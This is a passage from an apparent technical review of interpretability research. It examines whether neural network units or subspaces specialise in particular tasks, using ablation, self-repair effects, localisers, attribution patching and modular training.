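Removing part of a network can reduce performance by much less than that part normally contributes, because other parts partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a well-known case in the smallest GPT-2. In the test sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute heavily to this prediction. The model's score for the right name normally exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

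Removing a backup component may have no effect until the main part is gone. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in an intact model can't always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore test the removal of each component twice, first with the main part present and then with it absent, and look for components whose removal does more damage the second time. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the increase in damage depended on which heads were missing.

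The same approach works for clusters. If removing cluster A lowers the score by 2 points, removing cluster B lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 30, the extra 26-point drop shows that each cluster can compensate for the loss of the other. Testing every combination of three clusters takes only seven removals: each one alone, each pair, and all three.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like self-repair is not a response to damage. Suppose a core unit adds 10 to the score for the right answer, and a later unit always subtracts 40% of whatever the core unit adds. The score is 10 − 4 = 6. Removing the core unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The 4-point difference looks like self-repair, even though the later unit still subtracts 40% of what the core unit adds, which is now zero.

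The researchers tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models by changing a core signal in steps. A component that switches on only when the signal fails should do nothing until the signal is nearly gone, whereas one that follows a fixed rule should respond in proportion to the change. Of 81 later components, 68 responded significantly in proportion to the change, and 52 of these worked against the core signal. Straight lines fitted to three sizes of change also predicted the effects of other sizes that the researchers had held back. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten attention heads that the method could reach followed the same rule.

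*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) fits this account, since it describes layers correcting earlier ones on nearly every token in ordinary use. Both explanations may be right, because most components could follow a fixed rule while a few are true backups. In either case, the drop in performance after removing a part does not equal what that part was contributing.

How much other parts compensate also varies between models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured the two quantities separately in the Pythia family of language models, using the same kind of sentence. At each size, they removed enough attention heads to reduce the margin between the right and wrong names by 0.5. In the model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the margin ended slightly higher than before. In the model with 12 billion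 parameters, about 0.38 of the loss remained. Much of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the name the model is about to give. These heads were far more active in the smaller model, so they had more suppression to release.

Compensation could also vary between tasks, which would distort a table of clusters and tasks. If a cluster contributes equally to logic and arithmetic but only arithmetic has a backup, removing the cluster will harm only logic. The researcher would label the cluster "logical" even though it contributes just as much to arithmetic. Measuring the cluster's direct contribution to each answer, as Gupta and colleagues did for the heads they studied, would reveal the mistake.

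### Damage upstream

Parts near the input cause the opposite problem, because everything later depends on them. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) removed single layers from models that make predictions from tables of data and tracked prediction quality through the remaining layers. Quality often fell at first and then recovered. In the TabPFN family of models, it usually did not recover when the removed layer was an early one.

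Punjwani and Heck's model processes every problem through GPT-2, so removing a large enough group of GPT-2's units would harm performance on all five kinds of problem. This broad harm would not be evidence that the group is a general reasoning cluster. The right comparison is to remove random groups of units from the same layer, since this does similar upstream damage.

A cluster can also appear specialised because it processes input that a particular ability depends on. Suppose an early cluster recognises digits. Removing it would make the network fail at arithmetic problems but not at syllogisms, which contain no digits, so the cluster would appear to specialise in mathematics. Writing the numbers as words would help distinguish the two explanations. If the network can still add "three" and "four" without the cluster, then the cluster recognises digits rather than doing the arithmetic.

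## Starting from the function and finding the units that carry it

Researchers can also start by choosing tasks, then find the units that each task depends on and check whether different tasks depend on different units. Because they choose the tasks first, they don't have to decide what to call each group of units afterwards.

A method that ranks units by their importance to a task returns a top 1% for every task, even if all the tasks use the same units. A set of "logic units" found this way is therefore no evidence of specialisation until the researcher compares it with the sets for other tasks and tests what else fails when those units are removed.

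### Units that respond and units that matter

Neuroscientists find specialised brain regions with a localiser, which compares activity under two conditions that differ in one respect. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. In all ten models, removing the top 1% of these units hurt performance on language tasks far more than removing random units.

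The results for reasoning were mixed. The researchers looked for units for demanding thought by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for units for theory of mind (reasoning about other people's beliefs) by comparing stories about a person with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph. Removing the selected units had the expected effect on mathematics in three of ten models and on questions about beliefs in four of ten.

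Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the reasoning tests on 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters (*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, 2025). Removing the selected units lowered accuracy no more than removing control units did. On one mathematics test, removing the units with the lowest activation lowered accuracy more than removing the selected ones. On all three tests of theory of mind, removing the units selected with arithmetic lowered accuracy more than removing those selected with stories about beliefs.

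A unit's strong response doesn't show that it affects the answer, and even a unit that affects every answer may not be specialised. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a few units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in their layer. A localiser is likely to pick these units because their activations differ greatly between almost any two conditions, and removing them can severely damage a model's performance on any task. This might be why removing the language units left AlKhamissi and colleagues' models unable to do any task written in words.

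A statistically significant preference can still be very weak. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports theory-of-mind units with a p-value below 0.001, but their selectivity was only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 1.39 for the language units in the same model.

### Attribution patching

Han and colleagues used a method that considers both a neuron's response and its effect on the answer. It needs minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". For each neuron, attribution patching calculates

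attribution = (z − z′) × g.

Here z is the neuron's activation on the original version and z′ is its activation on the alternative. The gradient g is how quickly the model's preference for the right answer rises with the neuron's activation. The product estimates how much replacing z with z′ would reduce that preference.

| Neuron | Activation on "keys" | Activation on "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
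|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A localiser would choose neuron 2, which responds to the difference between the two sentences but has no influence on the verb. Only neuron 1 both responds to the difference and influences the verb. Neuron 3 has a strong influence on the verb but does not distinguish the two sentences.

The method is fast because it scores every neuron by running the model on both versions and calculating the gradients once. Replacing neurons one at a time would take more than a million runs per problem in the models Han and colleagues studied.

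The calculation can be inaccurate because it assumes that the gradient stays constant between z′ and z. Suppose a later unit passes on only the part of an activation above 2. If the activation is 3 on the original version and 0 on the alternative, replacing it lowers the output by 1. But the gradient at 3 is 1, so the estimated drop is 3. Hanna and colleagues consider basic attribution patching often inaccurate, so they average the gradient over several points between the two versions. In this example, the average gradient between 0 and 3 is 1/3, which gives the correct drop of 1. Han and colleagues kept the basic method, which had scored well on a benchmark, and checked its results by ablation.

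### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues took their four domains from neuroscience, where each corresponds to a known network in the human brain.

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a minimal pair |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses stand" and "The actress stands" |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =" |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Whether a rubber duck or an iron chain floats |
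| Social reasoning | 9 | How Ali feels after winning or losing a competition |

The researchers studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and kept only the problems for which a model answered both versions correctly. They included a task only if the model did this on at least 60% of the task's pairs. Guessing would give 25%. For each task, they then selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. All of these neurons are in the feedforward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position in the text separately.

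To compare two tasks, the researchers divided the number of neurons shared by their two sets by the number in at least one of the sets. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If two sets of 1,311 neurons have an overlap of 12.9%, they share 300 neurons, or 23% of each set, so even tasks from the same domain differ in most of their top neurons. An overlap of 3.0% means that they share about 6% of each set. This is much more than expected by chance, since two random sets of this size would share about one neuron.

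The researchers then used counterfactual ablation to remove the neurons selected for one task, and measured accuracy on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. This test is stricter than a comparison with random neurons, because all the sets are the same size and each is important for some task.

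| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning contributes most to the average loss of 25.9 points because its 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons and it has the largest losses. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1 points. The ablation result for social reasoning was not statistically significant on its own.

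The size of the losses also depends on the type of ablation. When the researchers switched to mean ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Each domain's neurons still mattered most to that domain, but the model could solve most of the problems without the information those neurons carry.

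### The separation fades in larger sets

The top 0.1% is an arbitrary cut-off, so Han and colleagues tried others. The overlaps below are averages across all six models. The losses are for Qwen2.5-32B, with each domain weighted equally.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
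| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance explains only part of the increase. Two random sets, each containing 5% of the neurons, would have an overlap of 2.6%, well below the 10.2% between domains. The models therefore seem to have a small number of fairly specialised neurons for each domain and many less important ones that serve several domains. Removing more neurons to disable physical reasoning impairs it further but also does more harm to other abilities.

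### Shared vocabulary and a weaker model

Han and colleagues also clustered the 46 tasks by their overlaps, without using the domain labels. The adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the four domains was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. They set the number of clusters to four in advance, so the result supports their domains but can't show that the tasks naturally form four groups.

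Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, which could produce the same clusters. The researchers therefore clustered the tasks again, using four measures of how similar the problems' wording was.

| Basis for clustering the tasks | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Overlap of top neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
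| Qwen2.5-32B's input embeddings | 0.04 |

They also calculated how much more two tasks overlapped when both came from the same domain, after accounting for similar wording. The difference was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three of the measures, but only 0.14 with sentence embeddings. That smaller difference was still significant, so similar wording does not fully explain the greater overlap within domains, but similar meaning may explain much of it.

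These controls cover the problems but not the form of the answers. The researchers measured each neuron at the last position before the answer, where the model computes its next word, so neurons that help produce numbers could link many arithmetic and coding tasks even if the reasoning differed. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share one template with two worked examples. Using the same template and possible answers for problems from different domains would test for both effects.

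As another check, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on the small version of GPT-2 that Punjwani and Heck used as the first stage of their model. GPT-2 got both versions right for 77% of the language pairs but for under 10% of the pairs in each reasoning domain. When it failed, it had usually given the same answer to both versions. Overlap was still 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.57, which was borderline significant. The problems alone therefore don't produce the strong separation in the larger models. But GPT-2 differs from those models in many ways besides its ability to reason, so comparing one large model early and late in its training would be more informative.

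### Arithmetic and logic in one domain

Logical and mathematical reasoning form separate clusters in Punjwani and Heck's plot, whereas Han and colleagues put both in one domain, formal reasoning. It contains nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven tasks with code or simple algorithms. They grouped these because all three kinds engage the same network in the human brain. They report that different kinds of formal task, such as mathematics and code, share more neurons than tasks from different domains do, but they give no separate overlap figure for arithmetic and logic.

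The average for the domain doesn't show how much arithmetic and logic tasks overlap, because only 36 of its 190 pairs of tasks combine the two. If the overlap in those pairs were 3.1%, no higher than between formal reasoning and other domains, the remaining pairs would need to average only 16.8% to produce the reported 14.2%. The clustering result doesn't show it either. If the algorithm had grouped the four logic tasks with the language tasks and placed every other task correctly, the adjusted Rand index would be 0.76.

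Even a direct comparison would be hard to interpret because of how the researchers built the logic problems. In three of the four logic tasks, the two versions of each problem have the same premises and possible conclusions, but one asks which conclusion is right and the other asks which is wrong. A neuron that computes the conclusion could have the same activation in both versions, which would give it an attribution of zero. The method would then favour neurons that respond to the words "right" and "wrong". In the arithmetic tasks, by contrast, changing a number changes the calculation. A fairer comparison would use logic problems in which one premise changes and the question stays the same.

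### Why Hanna and colleagues found less separation

Hanna and colleagues compared five tasks about the form of language, such as making verbs agree with subjects, with five that use language for something else, such as tracking objects or recalling capitals. For each task, they searched five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

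Circuits for the form tasks had a median overlap of 15% with one another. The median was 11% among circuits for the other tasks and also 11% between the two groups, so overlap hardly depended on whether two circuits came from the same group. The circuits for simple arithmetic and for choosing a year later than a given one did not overlap much either, though both tasks involve numbers.

The division was clearer when the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another task. They measured the result on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on misleading input and 1 is its normal performance. Circuits recovered only a small part of the performance on other tasks in their own group, with a median of 0.11 between form tasks and 0.14 between the others. They recovered almost none on tasks in the other group, with a median of 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other.

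This is less separation than Han and colleagues found, but the two teams asked different questions. Hanna and colleagues' second group combines abilities that Han and colleagues would assign to different domains, so Han and colleagues would predict low overlap within it. A circuit that preserves 85% of performance also has to include general-purpose components, and every circuit included all of the model's feedforward blocks. The top 0.1% of neurons can leave out most of those components. Model size may matter too, since Han and colleagues' smallest model is three times as large as Hanna and colleagues' largest.

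### Task variance in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks trained on several tasks give a simpler setting for the same question. In 2019, Yang and colleagues introduced a measure called fractional task variance. For unit i and tasks A and B, it is

(Varᴬ − Varᴮ)/(Varᴬ + Varᴮ),

where Varᴬ is how much the unit's activation varies across examples of task A, and Varᴮ is the same for task B. If the variances are 9 and 1, the result is 0.8. A value of 1 means that the unit varies only during task A, and −1 means that it varies only during task B.

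Saha and colleagues count a unit as specialised if this value is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which requires one variance to be more than three times the other. They trained 256-unit networks on 11 tasks and compared two tasks that have little in common, the opposite-direction and stronger-stimulus tasks. In networks with softplus, a smooth activation function that stays near zero for negative inputs, 74% of the units were specialised, compared with only 30% in networks with tanh.

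In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) divided each task into periods, because a network may first process a stimulus and then hold it in memory. They calculated each unit's variance in each period and clustered the units with similar patterns. This can reveal a group of units that serves the same step in several tasks, which a comparison of whole tasks would miss. However, they chose the clusters that were furthest apart relative to their width, so the separation is weak evidence without a null model.

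The effect of the activation function is not settled. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports that networks with ReLU and sigmoid units have similar patterns of activity, and that tanh networks differ from both. Driscoll and colleagues, however, say the modular organisation of their networks does not depend on the activation function. One possible explanation, for which Saha and colleagues cite Driscoll and colleagues, is that tanh networks have modular structure that does not line up with individual units.

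### Units, rotations and skewed axes

To test this, Saha and colleagues multiply a network's list of activations, h, by a square table of numbers, Q. They split the result, z = Qh, into three parts, one for each of the two tasks and one for everything else. They define three levels of modularity, which differ in the kinds of Q they allow.

- **Unit-level:** Q can only reorder the units, so each task must have its own units.
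- **Orthogonal:** Q can rotate the axes, so each task must have its own set of directions, at right angles to those of the other task.
- **Linear:** Q can also stretch and skew the axes, within a limit, so the two sets of directions need not be at right angles.

Suppose task 1 needs a quantity s, task 2 needs a quantity t, and two units have the activations s + t and t. Changes in s affect only the first unit, while changes in t affect both equally, so the two directions are 45° apart. Neither reordering nor rotation can separate them, but a skewed pair of axes can. The first coordinate is the first unit's activation minus the second's, which equals s, and the second coordinate is the second unit's activation, which equals t. Setting the first coordinate to zero and converting back gives both units the activation t, which removes s and leaves t intact.

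For the recurrent networks, the researchers learned Q by training two simple readouts, one to produce the answers to task 1 from the first part of z and one to produce the answers to task 2 from the second part. They then ran the full network on new examples, setting one part of z to zero at every step and converting the result back into activations, and measured accuracy.

They summarise the outcome with a double dissociation index:

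DDI = smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss,

or zero if this is negative. For example, they trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue.

| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

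The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is the smaller intended loss minus the larger unintended one, 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This is high for the task, because random guessing is 50% accurate and would lower accuracy by only about 37 points. Removing all activity outside the two subspaces harmed both judgements equally, so the networks also relied on that activity. Reordering and rotation gave an index near zero in these networks, so only skewed axes revealed the separation.

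The pattern was different for the two tasks that Saha and colleagues compared in the networks trained on 11 tasks.

| Activation function | Units | Rotated axes | Skewed axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, a researcher could find much of the specialisation by examining units. In the tanh networks, 30% of units looked specialised by their variance, but removing units did too much unintended damage to produce any dissociation. For softplus, the skewed axes scored slightly lower than the rotated ones, even though the linear level also allows every rotation. This shows that the search for Q doesn't always find the best answer, so a low score could mean that the search failed.

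### Could the transformation create the separation?

With 256 units, Q contains 65,536 numbers, so training it might produce a separation by chance. The researchers also saved Q every 100 rounds of training and kept the version that scored best on an approximate measure of dissociation, which partly selects for the result they wanted to test.

Saha and colleagues tested on 500 new examples of each task to check whether Q had fitted random features of the training examples. If it had, the dissociation should shrink or disappear on the new ones. This test can't show whether a flexible transformation would separate any two tasks, so they ran further controls.

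- They gave random transformations the same amount of stretching as the learned ones. In the motion and colour networks, the average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned transformations.
- They shuffled the correct answers and learned Q again, which gave an average of 0.010.
- They tried to separate tasks that share a computation. One pair involved comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The highest index for this pair, over all the settings they tried, was 0.052 with softplus and 0.000 with tanh.

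The random transformations are a weak control because nobody searched for good ones. Shuffling the answers involves a search, but it leaves no real pattern for the readouts to learn, so a low index is unsurprising. The overlapping tasks are the most convincing control, because the search used correct answers and still failed to separate the tasks.

Ablation also guards against assuming that a network uses all the information its activity carries. The researchers found a single direction whose activity accounted for 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion signal, and another that did almost as well for colour. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks evidently did not need those particular directions.

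### Retrieval in vision and language models

The results for larger models come from retrieval instead of ablation. For vision models, Saha and colleagues redrew 100 photographs in each of 100 artistic styles. They learned one subspace for content and one for style, and found each picture's nearest neighbours in both. In Swin-Base, neighbours in the style subspace were 16.1 times as likely to share the picture's style as neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 with rotated axes and 1.1 when Q could only reorder the units. The method largely failed on the ResNet family, where even skewed axes gave ratios close to 1.

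For language models, the researchers separated a sentence's grammatical structure from its meaning. Reordering the units of GPT-2 XL gave the structure subspace no advantage at finding sentences with the same structure. With skewed axes, the meaning subspace was about 5% as accurate as the structure subspace on this task. The reverse comparison is less certain because sentences with the same meaning often shared words, and a subspace could match those words without representing meaning.

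Shuffling the content and style labels brought the results for Swin-Base close to chance, so the method does not separate arbitrary labels. But retrieval shows only how a model arranges information. For future work, Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace and checking whether the model loses its ability to recognise objects but can still judge textures.

### Do single neurons specialise?

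Han and colleagues found specialised neurons in language models, while Saha and colleagues found little separation between units in the models they studied. These results are compatible, partly because the two teams divided abilities differently. Han and colleagues put grammar and word meaning in a single language domain, so their results give no reason to expect separate neurons for structure and meaning.

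The studies also examined different units. Han and colleagues used neurons inside the feedforward blocks, each of which applies its own nonlinear function. Saha and colleagues used the coordinates of a model's representation near its output, which combine contributions from many neurons. AlKhamissi and colleagues and Jamaa and colleagues also used the outputs of whole layers, which may be another reason their results for reasoning were weaker.

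Single neurons can therefore specialise in some networks and for some divisions between tasks, though usually only partly. A negative result for neurons does not rule out specialised subspaces. Han and colleagues did not look for subspaces, so arithmetic and logic might occupy separate ones in their models even if they share many neurons.

### What this means for a plot of weights

The tanh networks show that a network can have specialised subspaces without a specialised group of units. A weight plot with one dot per unit can't show this kind of specialisation as a cluster, because every unit may contribute to both tasks. Recolouring the dots wouldn't change this, and a lack of clusters wouldn't be evidence against specialised subspaces.

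Specialised neurons might also be hard to see in a plot. Han and colleagues selected 0.1% of neurons per task, so the 46 tasks together cover at most 4.6% of a model's neurons. In the smallest model, a task's set averages about 33 of the 32,768 neurons in each layer. The directions with the most variance would mainly reflect the other neurons. Colouring every dot as logical, mathematical or contextual would also be misleading if most neurons are unimportant for these tasks or serve several of them.

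Neither study tested whether units with the same function have similar weights, so neither validates clusters found from weights. A researcher could test this by using attribution patching to select neurons for each of two tasks, then confirming their roles by ablation. They could then check whether the weight vectors of neurons for the same task are closer together than those of random neurons from the same layer with vectors of similar length. If so, clusters in the weights could help locate specialised neurons in that model. If not, the neurons would still be specialised, but plotting their weights would not be a good way to find them.

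## Training networks to cluster, and checking whether they specialise

Researchers can test whether clustered weights cause specialisation by training a network to have clusters and checking whether it specialises more than an ordinary network trained on the same task.

If training a network to cluster doesn't make it specialise, clusters can't guarantee specialisation. The clusters that form in ordinary training could still be a sign of it, because one thing can help predict another without causing it.

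The experiments also impose groups of connections rather than clusters of points in a weight plot. If a layer consists of completely separate modules, units in different modules have non-zero weights on different inputs, so their incoming weight vectors are at right angles. The modules would appear as separate clusters in a plot only if the units within each module also had similar weights.

### Rewarding connections inside modules

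Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided a layer's inputs and outputs into matching groups, or modules, and scored the division by its clusterability:

C = (sum of squared weights inside modules)/(sum of all squared weights).

In the earlier example of two inputs and two outputs, with weights of 0.9 inside each group and 0.1 between groups, C is 1.62/1.64, or 0.99. If the weights were random and the layer had k modules of equal size, C would be about 1/k.

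The researchers first measured ordinary networks, using spectral clustering to choose the groups. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a C of 0.6 with two groups, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. Unequal group sizes may explain part of this small excess. If the clustering put 70% of the inputs and 70% of the outputs in one group, random weights would give a C of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

They then trained networks to minimise

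(error on the task) − λC,

where λ sets how strongly training favours clusters. Before training, they split the units into equal blocks of neighbours. In a new network this choice costs nothing, because the order of the units is arbitrary. In a language model that has already been trained, the blocks may cut across whatever structure exists. Even so, two passes through the fine-tuning data were enough to make Pythia-70M, a small language model, highly clustered.

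| Number of modules | Chance | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Because C squares the weights, a network can have many weak connections between modules that barely lower its score. For example, if all the weights inside modules have one size and all the weights between them have another, a network with four modules and a C of 0.966 would still have about a quarter of its total absolute weight between modules.

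Training a network to form modules does not necessarily change how it solves its task. The researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition until it solved the task completely and every part was fully clustered. Its embeddings had almost the same wave patterns as those of ordinary networks, so the researchers concluded it had learned the same algorithm.

### Switching modules on and off

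Golechha and colleagues ran two tests to find out what the modules did. In the "on" test, they kept one module active and set the activations of all the others in the layer to zero, which shows whether that module is sufficient. In the "off" test, they set only that module's activations to zero, which shows whether it is necessary.

In a CIFAR-10 classifier with four modules, some modules were necessary and sufficient for recognising one class. For example, one module could recognise deer with the other three switched off, and accuracy on deer collapsed without it. In an early version of the paper, the researchers took this as evidence that training for modules makes them specialise. But they found similar specialisation when they divided the units of ordinary networks into blocks, and in the revised version they conclude that the modules did not bring the expected benefits.

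Any block of units is likely to matter more for some classes than for others, so a reader who saw only the modular network's results would wrongly attribute this difference to its modules.

The language models showed little specialisation with or without modules. When the researchers trained a version of Gemma to be modular on chemistry questions, its modules did not specialise in different topics, and the model performed worse.

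For GPT-2, the researchers counted how many modules could predict the right word on their own. According to the main text, only one or two modules could do so for most samples in the modular model, compared with three or four for many samples in the ordinary one, which would suggest specialisation. But in an appendix, the same graph is described as showing that three of the modular model's four modules were often sufficient. In another test on one layer, no single module was enough for about 80% of the samples in the modular model. These descriptions can't all be true of the same test, so the GPT-2 results are weak evidence for either view.

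Modular training made circuits smaller. For each CIFAR-10 class, the researchers repeatedly removed connections that didn't contribute to recognising it and counted the parameters that remained. The ordinary network's circuits had on average 61.25% more parameters than the modular network's. The missing connections between modules are too few to explain this directly. The researchers count 1,024 of them among 271,424 parameters. Four equal modules in a 64-by-64 layer would have 3,072 missing connections between them, but that is still only about 1% of the network. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but circuits for different classes can all be small and still use the same units.

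### Two modules joined by a few connections

Béna and Goodman trained their two-module networks, which specialised strongly only when Q was close to its maximum, on a task that is easy to divide between the modules. Each module sees one handwritten digit. The network has to report one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if not. Each module can recognise its own digit without help and needs to know only whether the other digit is odd or even, which is one bit of information. If modular structure were enough to produce specialisation, it should do so on this task.

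With 25 units per module, there are 625 possible connections in each direction. If a fraction p of them exists, the modularity score is

Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)).

Q is 0.4 when about 69 of the 625 connections exist and 0.49 when about six do. The researchers measured specialisation in three ways.

- **Probing:** They froze the network and trained a separate one to name each digit from one module's activity.
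- **Ablation:** They trained a readout to name both digits from the two modules together, then blanked one module and measured the loss for each digit.
- **Correlation:** They kept one digit the same, varied the other, and measured how similar a module's activity stayed.

They rescaled each result so that 0 means no link between the module and the digit, and 1 means a perfect link. A module's specialisation is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and the network's is half the difference between its two modules' specialisations. For example, if a probe on one module identifies the first digit correctly 91% of the time and the second 28% of the time, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, because chance is 10%. That module's specialisation is 0.7. If the other module shows the reverse pattern, its specialisation is −0.7, and the network's is (0.7 − (−0.7))/2 = 0.7.

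All three measures rose steeply only near the maximum Q. Their agreement makes the result more convincing, since each measure has a weakness. A probe can detect information that the module holds but never uses, and the ablation test uses a new readout instead of the network's own outputs.

The researchers then varied the task, the resources and the design to find out when modules do specialise.

- **Related inputs:** When the two digits were often the same, specialisation disappeared, because recognising one digit already gave most of the information about the other. When the modules received letters from two separate sets, they specialised more than with digits.
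- **Scarce resources:** If each module saw only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules mattered most. If both modules saw both digits, the size of the modules mattered most, and they specialised when each was too small to recognise two digits.
- **Outputs:** A narrow layer of five units before the output increased specialisation, as did a shared output. With separate outputs, the more confident module gave the network's answer, and one module often took over all the decisions. It then had to know both digits, so it scored as unspecialised.

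That last case is arguably a division of labour too, with one module making the decision and the other informing it, but the measures can't detect it because they test only whether each module specialises in one digit.

Specialisation also changed while the networks ran. In networks with many connections between modules, it dropped as soon as the modules began exchanging signals. When the images were noisy, it kept falling, because each step brought more information worth sharing. When one digit appeared before the other, both modules at first specialised in the visible digit. The weights are the same at every step, so no plot of them could show these changes.

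### Signals that cross between modules

A network can have few connections between modules and still mix their signals, because a signal passes through many connections on its way to the output. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (Sharma, Goodman and Akarca, 2026) argues that structural modularity produces functional modularity only if these multi-step paths stay within modules.

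A simple linear case shows how quickly signals can mix. Suppose that at each step a module keeps 90% of its signal and passes 10% to the other module. With two equal modules, this gives a Q of 0.4. After k steps, the share of the original signal in its own module is

(1 + 0.8ᵏ)/2.

The share of a signal in its original module is 90% after one step, 82% after two and 66% after five. A network that looks 90% separate from its connections would therefore have about a third of each signal in the wrong module after five steps. Béna and Goodman's networks ran for two to five steps, so this mixing might explain why a Q of 0.4 was not enough to make the modules specialise.

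The argument also applies when only one layer is modular. If the layers before it mix all the inputs and the layers after it mix all the outputs, every module can receive information about every class and affect every answer.

To measure multi-step paths, Sharma and colleagues put all of a recurrent network's weights in one table, W. Each entry of W × W is the total strength of the two-step paths between two units, each entry of W × W × W is the same for three-step paths, and so on. They added these tables together, giving less weight to longer paths, and kept the part that links inputs to outputs.

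Ten networks were trained to average noisy inputs that came in four groups. The best solution links each output equally to the inputs in its own group. The multi-step table had a correlation of 0.989 with this solution, compared with 0.238 for the recurrent weights alone. On a task that required multiplication, the correlations were 0.921 and 0.031.

This comparison makes the weights look less informative than they may be, because reordering the hidden units would scramble any groups in the table of recurrent weights without changing the multi-step table. Sorting the hidden units into groups first would be fairer. The researchers also haven't tested their main argument directly. They suggest calculating the multi-step table for networks with different amounts of modularity to see whether it shows where structure doesn't match function.

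### Sparse penalties without modules

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* trains networks with a penalty on their weights but imposes no modules. The main networks had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. They received two numbers, a and b, each written as seven binary digits, and calculated a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at the same time, with a separate block of outputs for each calculation.

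The researchers compared different strengths of an L1 penalty, with 30 training runs for each. They measured each weight's effect on each rule. For each rule, they then selected the quarter of each layer's weights with the largest effect, leaving out any with almost no effect. Finally, they calculated a score that is higher when the selected weights' effects are concentrated on fewer rules.

In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 without the penalty, 0.481 at strength 1 and 0.883 at strength 5. It was no higher at strength 10 (0.874). Most of the change came late. At strength 5, the score rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the training data to 0.883 after 5,000. The second layer specialised less, and the first remained largely shared.

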